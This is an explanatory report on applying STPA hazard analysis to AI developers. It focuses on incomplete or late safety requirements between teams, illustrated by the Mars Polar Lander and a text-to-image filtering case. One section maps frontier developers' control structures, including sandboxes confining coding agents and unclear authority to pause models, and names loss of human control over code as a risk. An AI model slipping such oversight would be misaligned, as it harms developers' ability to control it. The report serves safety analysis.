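# Organisational miscommunication as a source of unsafe control in AI development: incomplete safety requirements and deadline pressure

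## How control can be unsafe when nothing has broken

An AI product can harm people even when its model, filters and servers all work as specified. The people who knew what the product must never do may have told the people building it nothing, only part of what they knew, or everything but too close to launch for anyone to act on it. Safety engineers treat such cases as failures of control. They ask which person, team or program was supposed to keep another within limits, what information it had at the time, and whether its instructions arrived complete and in time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established method for asking these questions before an accident. Analysts use it to find hazards by examining decisions and commands instead of broken parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with John Thomas for machinery such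 as aircraft and power plants, and researchers have since begun to apply it to AI.

### Two accounts of an accident

The older account treats an accident as a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate it with a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under its operating pressure, and the fragments injure someone. An engineer using this account estimates how likely each event is, combines the estimates into a probability for the whole chain, and then tries to break the chain with a thicker wall, a barrier, a spare part or a checklist. Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the failures that could cause it, takes this approach.

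The arithmetic assumes that each part behaves in the whole system as it does when tested alone, that each event depends only on its neighbours in the chain, with no feedback loops, and that failures occur at random with a stable frequency. Leveson and Thomas grant that these assumptions hold well enough for the electromechanical systems engineers used to build, but the assumptions do not hold for software or people. A program does not wear out like a valve, and a wrong instruction will produce the same error every time the same conditions recur.

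Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), dates from the early 2000s. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can interactions between parts that all meet their specifications. Control here includes design features, operating procedures, regulation and the incentives inside a company, so a manager who sets priorities exercises control just as a thermostat does. STAMP also keeps the chain of failures as a special case, so an analyst who adopts it can still look for failed parts such as corroded tanks.

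### The terms, on a car ferry

Leveson and Thomas describe a day when some rental cars would not drive off the ferries that run between the islands and the mainland of Washington State. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. The devices disabled the cars during the crossing. None of the devices, cars or boats had failed, but the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

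A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. In the ferry incident, the loss was a service at a standstill. Injury, a breach of privacy and damaged trust are also losses, which is partly why the method suits AI products. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard was a rented car that its driver could not move. This stops the traffic on a full car deck with other drivers waiting behind, but would only be a nuisance in an empty car park. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they can influence the state of the car but have very little control over where its driver takes it.

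A *controller* is a person, team or program that makes decisions constraining something else, and a *control action* is the constraint or command it issues. The anti-theft device was a controller, and disabling the car was its control action. *Feedback* is the information a controller receives about what it controls. The device's feedback was readings of the car's motion and of whether the engine was running. The *process model* is the controller's beliefs or assumptions about what it controls. In a device, these are only stored values and built-in assumptions. The anti-theft device's assumption was that if a car moves with its engine off, a thief is moving it.

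An *unsafe control action* is a control action that creates a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or applied for the wrong duration. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, since no engineer would build in one that was always unsafe. For example, disabling a car is right when a thief is rolling it out of a driveway but wrong when it is on a ferry. A *loss scenario* describes how an unsafe control action could come about, or why a correct one could fail to take effect. On the ferry, the sensors could correctly report that the car is moving with its engine off, and the device could disable it because it cannot distinguish the ship's motion from a theft. With a real thief, the device could issue the correct command, but a loose wire between the device and the ignition could stop it from taking effect.

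The rental company was also a controller. It chose the device, evidently using a process model in which cars did not travel by sea, although the information needed to correct that model was well known on that coast. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, stresses that designers hold such models of a system just as operators do, and that the two groups' models have to agree. An analysis of the device alone would miss the company's choice of it, which was the decision that mattered.

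Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four kinds. The anti-theft device can illustrate them all, once theft counts as a loss too.

| How the control action is unsafe | With the anti-theft device |
|---|---|
| Not provided | A thief rolls the car away and the device leaves it drivable |
| Provided wrongly or in the wrong context | The device disables the car while a ferry is carrying it |
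| Too early, too late or out of order | The device disables the car only after the thief has reached the motorway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The device releases the car after a minute and the thief simply waits, or it keeps the car disabled after the ferry has docked |

An action counts as provided wrongly if it is the right action but too weak. The handbook's example is an automatic brake that comes on when the aircraft lands but applies too little force. The equivalent between people is an instruction that arrives on time but is missing a clause.

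Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete" because an action either happens or does not, and if it happens, its content, timing or duration can be at fault. This makes the categories complete, but an analyst using them can still miss a particular case, such as the ferry.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies the probable cause as premature shutdown of the descent engines, about 40 metres above the surface. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

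The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the flight software was to cut the engines on a signal from any one leg. But when the legs swung out, about 1,500 metres up, the movement tended to produce a brief false signal. In most of the tests that JPL describes, this signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to register, and one of between 10 and 20 milliseconds might.

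The project had a safety requirement (a statement of what a system or team must or must not do to prevent a hazard) that would have dealt with this. The software was to start sampling the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant. But it was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. When engineers carried the system requirements over into the software requirements specification, which set out what the programmers had to build, they included the instruction to sample early but left out the prohibition on using the readings early.

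The programmers wrote code that met the specification. It started reading the sensors early and stored any touchdown it registered. At 40 metres it checked each sensor for a fault. By then the false signal had long since ended, so the sensor passed the check, but the touchdown was still in memory, which was enough to cut the engines. JPL estimated that the lander then fell freely and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. For the next lander, due in 2001, engineers fixed the code with a single line that clears the stored value.

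Having only half of this requirement was probably more harmful than having none of it, because without the instruction to sample early, the programmers would have had little reason to read the sensors while the legs were moving. The prohibition was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but the text mentioned neither.

The tests had the same omission, because test engineers verify the requirements they are given. The engineers did check how the software would handle a broken sensor stuck permanently at "touchdown". The software correctly ignored it, which gave them some confidence, but a working sensor probably led to the lander's destruction.

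It is less clear who knew about the false signal than retellings suggest. JPL's own account describes the behaviour as "understood" in one passage, but a few pages later it finds that neither the systems engineers nor the software designers were aware of it. Both can be true if different people knew different things. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the signal, but its importance went unnoticed, and the board suspects that the mechanical engineers did not pass the result on soon enough. The systems engineers had written a general precaution without knowing how much this sensor needed it. The programmers reviewed the touchdown code on 30 June, two weeks after the leg test, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and the signal did not come up.

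A later test also missed the problem. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, but an error in a wiring drawing had kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. They rewired the sensors and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the signals now got through, but did not repeat the deployment.

Older methods might have caught the fault. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than fifty JPL experts drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. The team stopped pursuing this possibility after people at Lockheed Martin, the contractor, described how they thought the software behaved and how it had been tested.

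In STPA's terms, the flight software issued a control action too early because its process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had touched down. The engineers who wrote the software specification were also controllers, one level up. Their control action was the specification, which was unsafe because it was incomplete.

Time pressure may also have contributed. JPL reports that the project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of the previous one, that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods and a few worked 80, and that many key areas depended on a single person. The board judged that these conditions had led to "a breakdown in inter-group communications" and had left too little time to think about the side effects of daily decisions. The board was judging the project as a whole, so the link between long hours and this one missing sentence is a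 plausible inference.

### Three classes of unsafe control in AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and the text-to-image generators that some artists use for storyboards. The unsafe control actions they found fall into three classes.

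The most common causes of unsafe control were malfunctions, in which the controller does not work properly. For example, an insulin pump fails to release the required dose, or a sepsis model misleads a physician with a false alarm. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, such as developers setting a safety filter's threshold so that harmful images pass, or a data team picking the wrong clinical variables. The rest were failures of communication or coordination. Model developers might receive incomplete or incorrect safety requirements, or might not have enough time to address them before the deployment deadline.

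The researchers derived these possibilities from diagrams of each system and from talking to people who build or use such systems. They did not count incidents, and three cases cannot show how common each class is in the industry. The classes also overlap. Rismani and colleagues trace a badly designed filter to an analyst who had too little time to review a dataset and pass on requirements before launch. The filter's threshold is a poor design decision caused by a failure of communication. Someone who classifies the case only as a design problem will correct that threshold but not the communication failure, so the next threshold can go wrong in the same way.

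From here on, this report covers failures of communication and coordination. These include both incomplete requirements and lack of time before a deadline, since a complete requirement does not constrain anyone if it arrives too late to build. A *coordination hazard* is a hazard that arises from how teams inform, time or divide their decisions, with no component broken.

"Without technical failure" here means that no component departed from its specification, as a filter does when it crashes or a pump does when it sticks. Harmful output is still possible. A text-to-image product may show a user a violent picture even though the filter applied exactly the threshold its developers had set and the developers followed every requirement they had received. The engineering may also have been poor. JPL rightly writes of "software errors" in the Mars lander, because the code met the software specification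 but not the system requirement above it. Whether anything failed depends on which document the component is judged against, so an analyst who reports that nothing failed should say which one.

Even when a part breaks, the cause may lie elsewhere in the system. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots, missing that feedback, braked harder and longer than they needed to. Changing the software to provide the feedback was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

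## Mapping who controls what in an AI developer

An analyst using STPA first decides which losses to prevent and where the system's boundary lies. The analyst then draws the control structure, a map of all controllers, their control actions and their feedback. Every later step works from this map, so a team missing from it will probably be missing from the analysis too.

### Choosing the losses

Leveson and Thomas have the analyst first list everyone with a stake in the system, then ask what each of them values and turn each value into a loss. Patients value their privacy, for example, so a leak of medical records is a loss. "Human error" and "filter failure" do not belong on the list of losses because they are causes, and an analyst who lists causes this early has already decided where to look for problems.

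For AI systems, Rismani and colleagues consider death and injury, but also losses of performance, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and social harms, such as discrimination. Their list for the sepsis model has four losses: death or injury of an infant, lost time, damage to the physician's credibility, and a breach of patient privacy. The list for the image generators has six, none of them physical: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They advise listing four to six losses for most systems and never more than ten.

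It matters whose losses go on the list. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI coding agents used inside the company that develops them. It defines six losses from the developer's point of view, including the loss of proprietary information and of human control over the company's own code. It leaves harm to society for a separate, higher-level analysis, because including it would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That is defensible for a tool that stays in-house. But if a company sells to the public and lists only its own losses, its analysis will treat a leak of users' photographs as damage to its reputation. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to write down any loss they deliberately exclude, which at least lets readers object.

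The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss. Two to six are enough for a first round. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a training dataset that still identifies the people in it, which threatens privacy. A hazard has to name the specific condition, because wording such as "the product is in an unsafe state" is too general to help prevent an accident. Reversing a well-worded hazard produces a constraint that somebody must enforce. In the dataset example, the constraint is that the training data must not identify anyone.

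### Drawing the boundary

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around whatever its designers have some control over. The same test separates hazards from losses. Rismani and colleagues also consider how much the analyst knows about each part of the system and what existing regulations or policies require the analysis to achieve.

Rismani and colleagues drew their boundaries around processes rather than the model, because developers told them that they could see and influence little of what a model learns internally. Developers do control the choice of data, the measures used to judge the results, the threshold of a safety filter, and the way the model fits into a product. For the image generators, one boundary enclosed the collection and processing of data, another the development, evaluation and integration of the model, and a third the making and publishing of a particular storyboard.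 The researchers rejected "use of the demo" as too vague because nobody controls everything that people might do with an image generator, but an artist does control the prompts and the decision to publish.

A boundary around a process also takes in the handovers between teams, which an analysis of the model alone would miss.

The test of control also applies to suppliers. A developer that buys a dataset may have no say in how the seller collected it, but it can decide whether to accept the data and what to check first. In that case, the acceptance decision lies inside the boundary and the seller's methods lie outside it. Where an analyst uses several boundaries, as Rismani and colleagues did, the maps have to show the control actions and feedback that cross those boundaries. Otherwise the maps will miss a hazard that starts in data processing and causes its loss much later.

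### Drawing the control structure

Controllers with more authority sit higher on the map. Control actions point down from a controller to whatever it constrains, and feedback points up. Rismani and colleagues recommend a first version with three or four controllers and controlled processes, connected by four or five control actions. Leveson and Thomas would start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process if necessary.

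The map starts small because people have to be able to check it. In an aviation example, Leveson and Thomas group two or three pilots into a "flight crew" and replace buttons and levers with broad commands such as "climb". They add detail later, where the analysis needs it. An analyst at an AI developer can likewise begin with "product team" and separate the engineers from the product manager after finding that they receive different information.

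The feedback arrows follow from each controller's responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas show this with an aircraft's brake computer, which has to pulse the brakes in a skid. It can detect a skid from wheel speeds, so the map needs an arrow that carries them to the computer. Similarly, a person who sets the threshold of an image filter needs to know how many harmful images get through and how many harmless ones the filter blocks, so somebody has to supply both figures. The arrow's label should name both, because "feedback" or "status" would hide the fact that one of them never arrives.

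The resulting map differs from an organisation chart, which records who reports to whom. For example, a product team builds the product and works to the launch date, while a responsible ML team sets the product's safety and ethics requirements. The two teams may report to different executives and have no line between them on the chart, but the map connects them because the responsible ML team's requirements constrain the product team's work. An executive above both teams is left off the map if they issue nothing relevant to the hazard. The map also includes software controllers. Nine of the fifteen controllers in the map that Carlucci and colleagues drew are programs or automated mechanisms, which an organisation chart would omit.

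An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone uses it or that the recipient obeys. STPA covers those questions in its later steps.

### Arrows that constrain and arrows that inform

Much of the communication between teams is neither a command nor feedback. Rismani and colleagues draw such communication between collaborators as a sideways arrow because it informs the recipient without limiting what they may do.

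Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from other kinds of influence by authority and purpose. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control but has no authority over the controllers, so the declaration is feedback. A clearance from air traffic control is a control action, even though a pilot may disregard it when safety requires. Leveson and Thomas are not very concerned about mislabelling. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss it when listing unsafe control actions, but should find the same problem in the next step, when examining missing and late feedback. Analysts could also miss a binding safety requirement in the first of these steps if it is drawn as a sideways arrow, so it helps to settle early which requirements are binding.

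Safety teams are often hard to place on the map. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across the company. According to the company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the group recommends the safeguards that a powerful model needs before deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. On a map of the deployment decision, the group therefore provides information to the leadership, which takes the control action. If OpenAI changed the rule so that no model could launch without the group's consent, the group would become a controller of the launch, with its own arrow pointing down, even if its members and their expertise stayed the same.

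Rismani and colleagues encountered this change of position in the sepsis case. The warning model is formally an aid to the physician, who makes the final decision. Once a hospital requires physicians to follow the alerts, the model constrains their decisions, so the analyst has to draw it as a controller.

If the recipient can reject an adviser's recommendation and the work continues, the arrow between them represents information. If the work has to stop until someone with more authority intervenes, it represents a constraint. The distinction can blur in practice, for example when a leadership team has never rejected its advisers' recommendations. Because the team could still refuse the next one, it makes sense to draw the formal authority and note the habit beside it.

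### Where the facts come from

Documents are the easiest source to obtain, but they describe how an organisation intends to work. Safety researchers often call this "work as imagined" and distinguish it from work as done. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a composite of accounts from engineering companies, whose individual results are confidential. Almost everyone understood why a project had to meet certain conditions at each milestone before moving on, but under schedule pressure, project managers often skipped the milestone and assumed that the next phase would cover it. Interviews were needed to learn how often this happened, because a process manual would show a check at every milestone.

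In their interviews, the interviewer explains the purpose, promises anonymity, asks a few open questions and lets the interviewee lead the conversation. The interviewees should include managers, engineers and, if possible, customers. The analyst should also watch people work. Experts on the organisation then review the draft map, usually in several sessions, because each may know only part of it.

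Access varies widely. For the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. For the insulin system, they met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen participants. The image-generator maps therefore draw on the most people, but they describe such platforms in general rather than any one company's teams.

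People outside an organisation may know about hazards that are missing from its documents. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The city's public register of algorithms describes the program's data, the laws it implements, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. The researchers ran interviews, surveys and mapping workshops with city staff, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. This work identified hazards that were not evident from the register alone, including denial of benefits, a decline in the program's performance, and people's inability to contest a wrong decision.

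Only eight people took part, and the researchers did not speak to the program's developers, so the study is better evidence about use than about development. It also shows how information left out of a handover can be missing from later documents. The staff who maintain the register get their information from the program's product owner, the official who commissions and manages its development, so the register may lack anything the product owner leaves out.

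### Reading published frameworks for gaps

Outsiders usually have only documents to work from, and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for getting the most out of them. Fleming (2015) devised it in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* for systems that exist only as a description. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applies it to a plan for American airspace in which aircraft would follow paths computed in advance. Fleming and Leveson wanted to find problems while changes were still cheap, and they cite a defence estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions affecting safety are made in the early concept stages.

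The analyst starts with a "concept of operations", a document that explains in ordinary language how people will run a system and usually leaves many assumptions unstated. The analyst looks through it for control loops, noting who decides, what they act on and how they learn the result, and then checks whether each loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety constraint, and whether the controllers coordinate with one another.

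AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced models. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the companies' risk reports and with legislation from California and the European Union. They recorded any controller or feedback channel not named in these sources as absent, but assumed that practices universal in the industry were present.

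The map has 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, the process under control and a feedback channel. It raised about 50 separate points of completeness and consistency. The sources describe the mechanisms that enforce rules in some detail, but they are much thinner on who is in charge of the rules. Six of the rows concern governance decisions:

| Control action | Named controller | Named feedback |
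|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model in use | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |
| Decide how far to scale up, including whether to restrict deployment | Executive safety officer | None |
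| Allow temporary internal deployment before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |

In four of these rows, the public record shows a control action but not who carries it out. California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to find out who is responsible for them.

Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in the sources, which describe four enforcement mechanisms but not who writes the rules for each one. The mechanisms control access to sensitive resources, limit the commands an AI agent may run, test code changes for security problems, and confine the agent to a restricted environment. A mechanism can apply a rule perfectly and still be too permissive because the rule is out of date. If nobody is responsible for the rule, small exceptions can also accumulate without anyone reviewing them as a whole.

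The researchers also report that the sources name someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it. Their own table qualifies this finding. The executive safety officer can allow a temporary deployment before an audit, but can also "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. Still, the sources name nobody who can pull back a model already in use, which is a serious omission because a company would need to use that power quickly.

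Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a role missing from the public record may well exist inside the company. Their findings show only what an outsider cannot verify, so they do not establish that any company lacks an owner for these decisions. The generic developer is also a composite, so one company's document can hide a gap in another's framework. Other analysts might draw a somewhat different map from the same sources. An analyst inside a developer could settle many of these questions by asking who wrote a given rule and who would give the order to pause.

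*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's framework 75 per cent for reporting its governance structure. A framework can name its committees clearly and still leave gaps, because a control structure also needs to show what each committee can order and what feedback it receives.

### Signs of a bad map

A gap on a map may be a real gap in the organisation or the analyst's mistake. The map looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to go back and ask before reporting the gap as a finding.

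A map on which nearly all the arrows point down may indicate a problem. Leveson and Thomas often find managers trying to control work without any feedback, and say that adding it may do much to solve the problem. Reports also sometimes reach someone who has no power to act on them.

Every decision should have an owner. Leveson and Thomas point out that in a sample map of an engineering company, four controllers at the same level are supposed to coordinate a project, but nobody is responsible for making sure they do. The only person above all four is the company's president, who is unlikely to be the right person for that job. Having two owners can be as bad as having none if they issue conflicting orders or if each assumes the other has acted. If the duplication is deliberate, as when any of several operators may abort a dangerous operation, the map should show this.

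A safety team that gets no feedback is easy to overlook on a map, because its outgoing arrows make it look active. On one of the image-generator maps, Rismani and colleagues show a responsible AI analyst giving safety requirements for a dataset to product managers, who pass them on to data scientists. No arrow leads from the data scientists back to the analyst, who therefore has no direct way of learning whether the requirements arrived complete or whether the finished dataset meets them. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a step where someone approves the data's quality.

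## Listing the unsafe actions between two teams: the text-to-image case

Once the map is drawn, the analyst takes each control action in turn and asks when it would create a hazard. This third step of STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions. In the fourth step, the analyst works out how each of them could come about. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both steps to a text-to-image product, which generates pictures from written prompts. Rismani and colleagues later retold the case in PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for product managers, engineers and responsible AI analysts with no training in safety engineering. The 2023 paper is the better source for individual unsafe control actions, and the guideline explains more about their causes.

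### How the researchers worked

The image-generator maps are based on eight one-hour interviews with researchers, software engineers and managers who coordinated releases, all of whom had spent at least a year developing or evaluating image models. The 15 workshop participants were artists from six countries, who met for three 90-minute sessions. The study also used published material, including the data card for Google's image model Parti, which describes how its developers filtered the training data.

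The artists could explain how they used such tools, but the study's information about teams inside a developer comes from the eight interviews and public documents. In the interview script, people were also asked to skip any question they could not answer without revealing confidential information.

Rismani and colleagues analysed the three stages separately: data processing, model integration and use. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each stage, or 30 to 36 hours in total, not including the interviews and workshop. Three co-authors commented on drafts. Four of the authors had used such methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience of safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

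### Two teams in two arrangements

In data processing, the responsible ML team sets requirements for what the product team must filter out of the source data and what properties the finished dataset must have. The product team then designs the filters and chooses their thresholds. The map represents all the filters as one automated controller, below the product team in the chain of control.

The teams are arranged differently in model integration, where the map has three automated controllers. A prompt classifier checks the user's text and can block it, the image model generates pictures, and an output classifier checks those pictures and can block them too. The responsible ML team itself sets the thresholds and designs new filters for both classifiers. The product team adjusts the image model's parameters and limits what this version may draw. The six control actions the researchers examined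 at this stage all run from a team to a program, and neither team constrains the other.

When one team passes requirements down to another, part of a requirement can get lost. When teams work side by side, each can make a reasonable decision that is incompatible with the other's. For example, the product team might loosen the limits on the image model because it is relying on the output classifier, while the responsible ML team had set that classifier's threshold for a more restricted model. The same two teams may relate to each other differently from one stage to the next, so an analyst should check the relationship at each stage.

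The data-processing map also doesn't include lawyers as controllers, although according to the interviews they give both teams requirements on privacy and intellectual property. The analysis therefore had no control action under which to list a late or missing legal requirement.

### What the researchers found at each stage

| Stage | Control actions examined | Hazards | Unsafe control actions found |
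|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 4 of the 6 on the map | The training data are of poor quality, contain harmful content, or lack diversity | 22 |
| Model integration | 6 | The product generates an image that does not match the prompt, no image at all, or an unsafe image | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 3 | The filmmaker cannot make a video, or cannot meet the client's requirements, or the video spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

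Like the researchers' later results, these 47 entries are possible unsafe actions, not counted incidents. The 22 entries for data processing partly reflect how finely the researchers divided the problems, since they found more than five per control action there and fewer than three in model integration. The higher count therefore doesn't show that data processing is the most dangerous stage.

In data processing, the responsible ML team might not provide the filtering or dataset requirements, or might provide them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. Rismani and colleagues link late filtering requirements to all three hazards. They also ran a failure-mode analysis of this stage, examining how each filter could fail, and found many of the same filter problems but not the late requirements.

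Some problems with the filters could also start with a requirement. A filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The researchers note that these words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished product might fail to interpret prompts from artists in those groups. A product team told only to "remove non-English text" could build this filter and believe it had met the requirement.

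During model integration, the responsible ML team might not update the threshold of the prompt classifier or the output classifier before the new product launches. The team might also finish new filters too late for the launch, or design a prompt filter that blocks most of what users want to type. The product team might restrict the image model so tightly that users cannot create the pictures they want. The PHASE guideline, by Rismani and colleagues, adds unclear or incomplete filtering requirements to the problems at this stage.

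The guideline also gives an example in which the product team fails to set suitable thresholds for text prompts, although the 2023 paper assigns those thresholds to the responsible ML team. This may only be a mistake in the retelling. But in a company, the same confusion would be a finding, because each team might expect the other to set the threshold. The guideline lists unclear ownership of filter settings as one reason old thresholds stay in use.

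The entries for the filmmaker show that these problems are not limited to AI developers. A client might fail to give the filmmaker clear requirements, make them too restrictive, or send them late. The filmmaker might also stop entering prompts too soon, after the first few give disappointing results.

Readers can check only part of this work. The appendix to the 2023 paper lists all nine entries for use but only eight of the 16 for model integration. It repeats those eight under the heading for data processing, so the 22 data-processing entries are known only from two sample rows and descriptions in the text.

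The researchers checked their findings against published literature, but they note that little is published about late or missing requirements because companies usually keep problems with their internal processes confidential. The entries about the two teams, the study's most distinctive result, are therefore also the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

Linking entries to hazards also takes judgement. The 2023 paper links an old threshold in the output classifier only to unsafe images. But an old threshold can also be too strict, in which case the classifier would block harmless pictures and the user would get no image. For harmful training data, the 2023 paper lists losses of accessibility, quality and reputation, but the same researchers' later guideline replaces quality with diversity.

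### Writing an unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas build each entry from five parts: the controller, the way its action is unsafe, the control action, the context, and the hazard. The context is usually the hardest part to write. It has to describe the actual conditions under which the action is unsafe, because an analyst cannot turn the entry into a usable rule without them.

Suppose a developer is building an image generator for schools. An entry could read, "The responsible ML team provides the data-filtering requirements too late, when the product team has already filtered the data for a product that children will use, so the training data contain harmful content."

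In the 2023 paper, the context given for the corresponding entry is that the responsible ML team "provides requirements too late in the process". This repeats that the action is late, but readers can't tell from it when the requirements were due. A better entry names the event that the requirements must precede. For training data, that event is the start of filtering, or at the latest the start of training. Requirements that arrive a month before launch but after training may seem on time for the launch, but the model has already learned from the wrong data. The deadline for an output classifier's threshold may be much closer to launch because the team can change the threshold without retraining the image model.

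Two other mistakes are common. One is to state a controller's belief as the context, as in "when the responsible ML team thinks the product is for adults". The context should be the true state, that the product is for children. The mistaken belief is a possible cause to examine in the next step. The other mistake is to replace the context with the outcome, as in "the responsible ML team provides requirements that lead to violent images". This doesn't specify what was wrong with the requirements or in what circumstances.

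The complete entry below covers one control action in the school example, in which the responsible ML team, as controller, sets data-filtering requirements for the product team. The missing and late requirements come from the study, while the other cases and all the details about schools are illustrations.

| How the action is unsafe | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The product team is about to filter data for the school product and has no requirements for it | Poor quality, harmful content or lack of diversity |
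| Provided wrongly | The requirements cover sexual images but not graphic violence, and the source data contain both | Harmful content |
| Too late | The product team has already filtered the data and begun training | Poor quality, harmful content or lack of diversity |
| Too early | The product team has not yet decided that the product is for schools | Harmful content |
| Applied too long | Requirements written for an earlier product for adults are still in force for the school product | Harmful content |

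An incomplete requirement belongs under "provided wrongly", as does any action that is too weak. The PHASE guideline classifies incorrect actions inconsistently. Its definitions place them among actions the controller provides, but its list of questions places them among actions the controller does not provide. The second grouping could lead an analyst to treat an incomplete requirement as a missing one and check only whether the responsible ML team sent a document. The analyst would find that it had, and would overlook the missing clause about violence.

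The last row depends on whether the analyst treats a requirement as a standing rule, which can stay in force too long, or as a message that the team sends once, which has no duration. In the second case, the same problem appears as a failure to provide new requirements for the new product. The 2023 paper takes this approach and lists old thresholds under "not providing". Either approach works if the problem appears somewhere, so the analyst should check that another cell covers the case before marking a cell "not applicable".

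Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry even if people at the developer expect the output classifier to catch a violent picture, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard is missing or inadequate. In the school example, the classifier might still have its old threshold for adults. Keeping the entry does not imply that every late requirement leads to harm.

The analyst can reverse an entry in the list to get a constraint, just as with a hazard. Here, the constraint is that the responsible ML team must provide the filtering requirements before the product team starts filtering. This doesn't show whether the team can provide them in time, so the analyst still has to find out why they might be late.

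### Finding out why it could happen

The PHASE guideline suggests that an analyst can easily find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. For the study's 47 entries, that would be 94 to 235 scenarios, so an analyst needs to decide where to begin. Later researchers have narrowed the work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) develops loss scenarios for only some of the unsafe control actions it lists, and Carlucci and colleagues illustrate the method on a single hazard. In the text-to-image case, late filtering requirements are a sensible place to start because they can contribute to all three data hazards, although the number of hazards does not indicate how serious they are.

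Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller may act unsafely. The controller itself may fail, it may make decisions in an inadequate way, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. For a team, inadequate decision-making and a wrong process model are usually the most useful to explore. In the guideline, Rismani and colleagues describe four causes that are relevant to requirements between the two teams.

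**An overloaded review queue.** The responsible ML team receives several review requests at once and cannot deliver its requirements on time, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. Leveson and Thomas describe a close parallel in which an aircraft's brake computer reaches the correct decision but processes the information too slowly, so the brakes come on late. Whether the queue delays a particular product depends partly on how fast requests arrive, how fast the team handles them and how it prioritises them. The analyst also needs to know whether anyone tells the product team that its request is still waiting.

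Late or missing product context can cause several of the unsafe control actions in the table. The responsible ML team cannot write suitable requirements until it knows what the product is for and who will use it. If the product team does not explain this, the responsible ML team can wait, which delays the requirements, or guess and issue generic ones, which may be incomplete. Generic filters may also remove too much, including images of cultures that the product's users want to depict.

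The guideline describes the product team as withholding the context but gives no reason. Leveson and Thomas would regard this scenario as incomplete. The product team may not yet have chosen its users, it may not realise that the choice affects the filters, or nobody may have asked. A form with a question about intended users would help in the last case but not in the first.

Without an agreed policy for setting a product's requirements, the responsible ML team may improvise or rely on brainstorming among its own members. Similar products can then receive different requirements, and one reviewer may omit a clause that another would have included. In STPA's terms, this is an inadequate way of making decisions. Similarly, an aircraft crew might see a fault warning from the brake computer but leave the computer on because the operating procedures do not include an instruction to switch it off.

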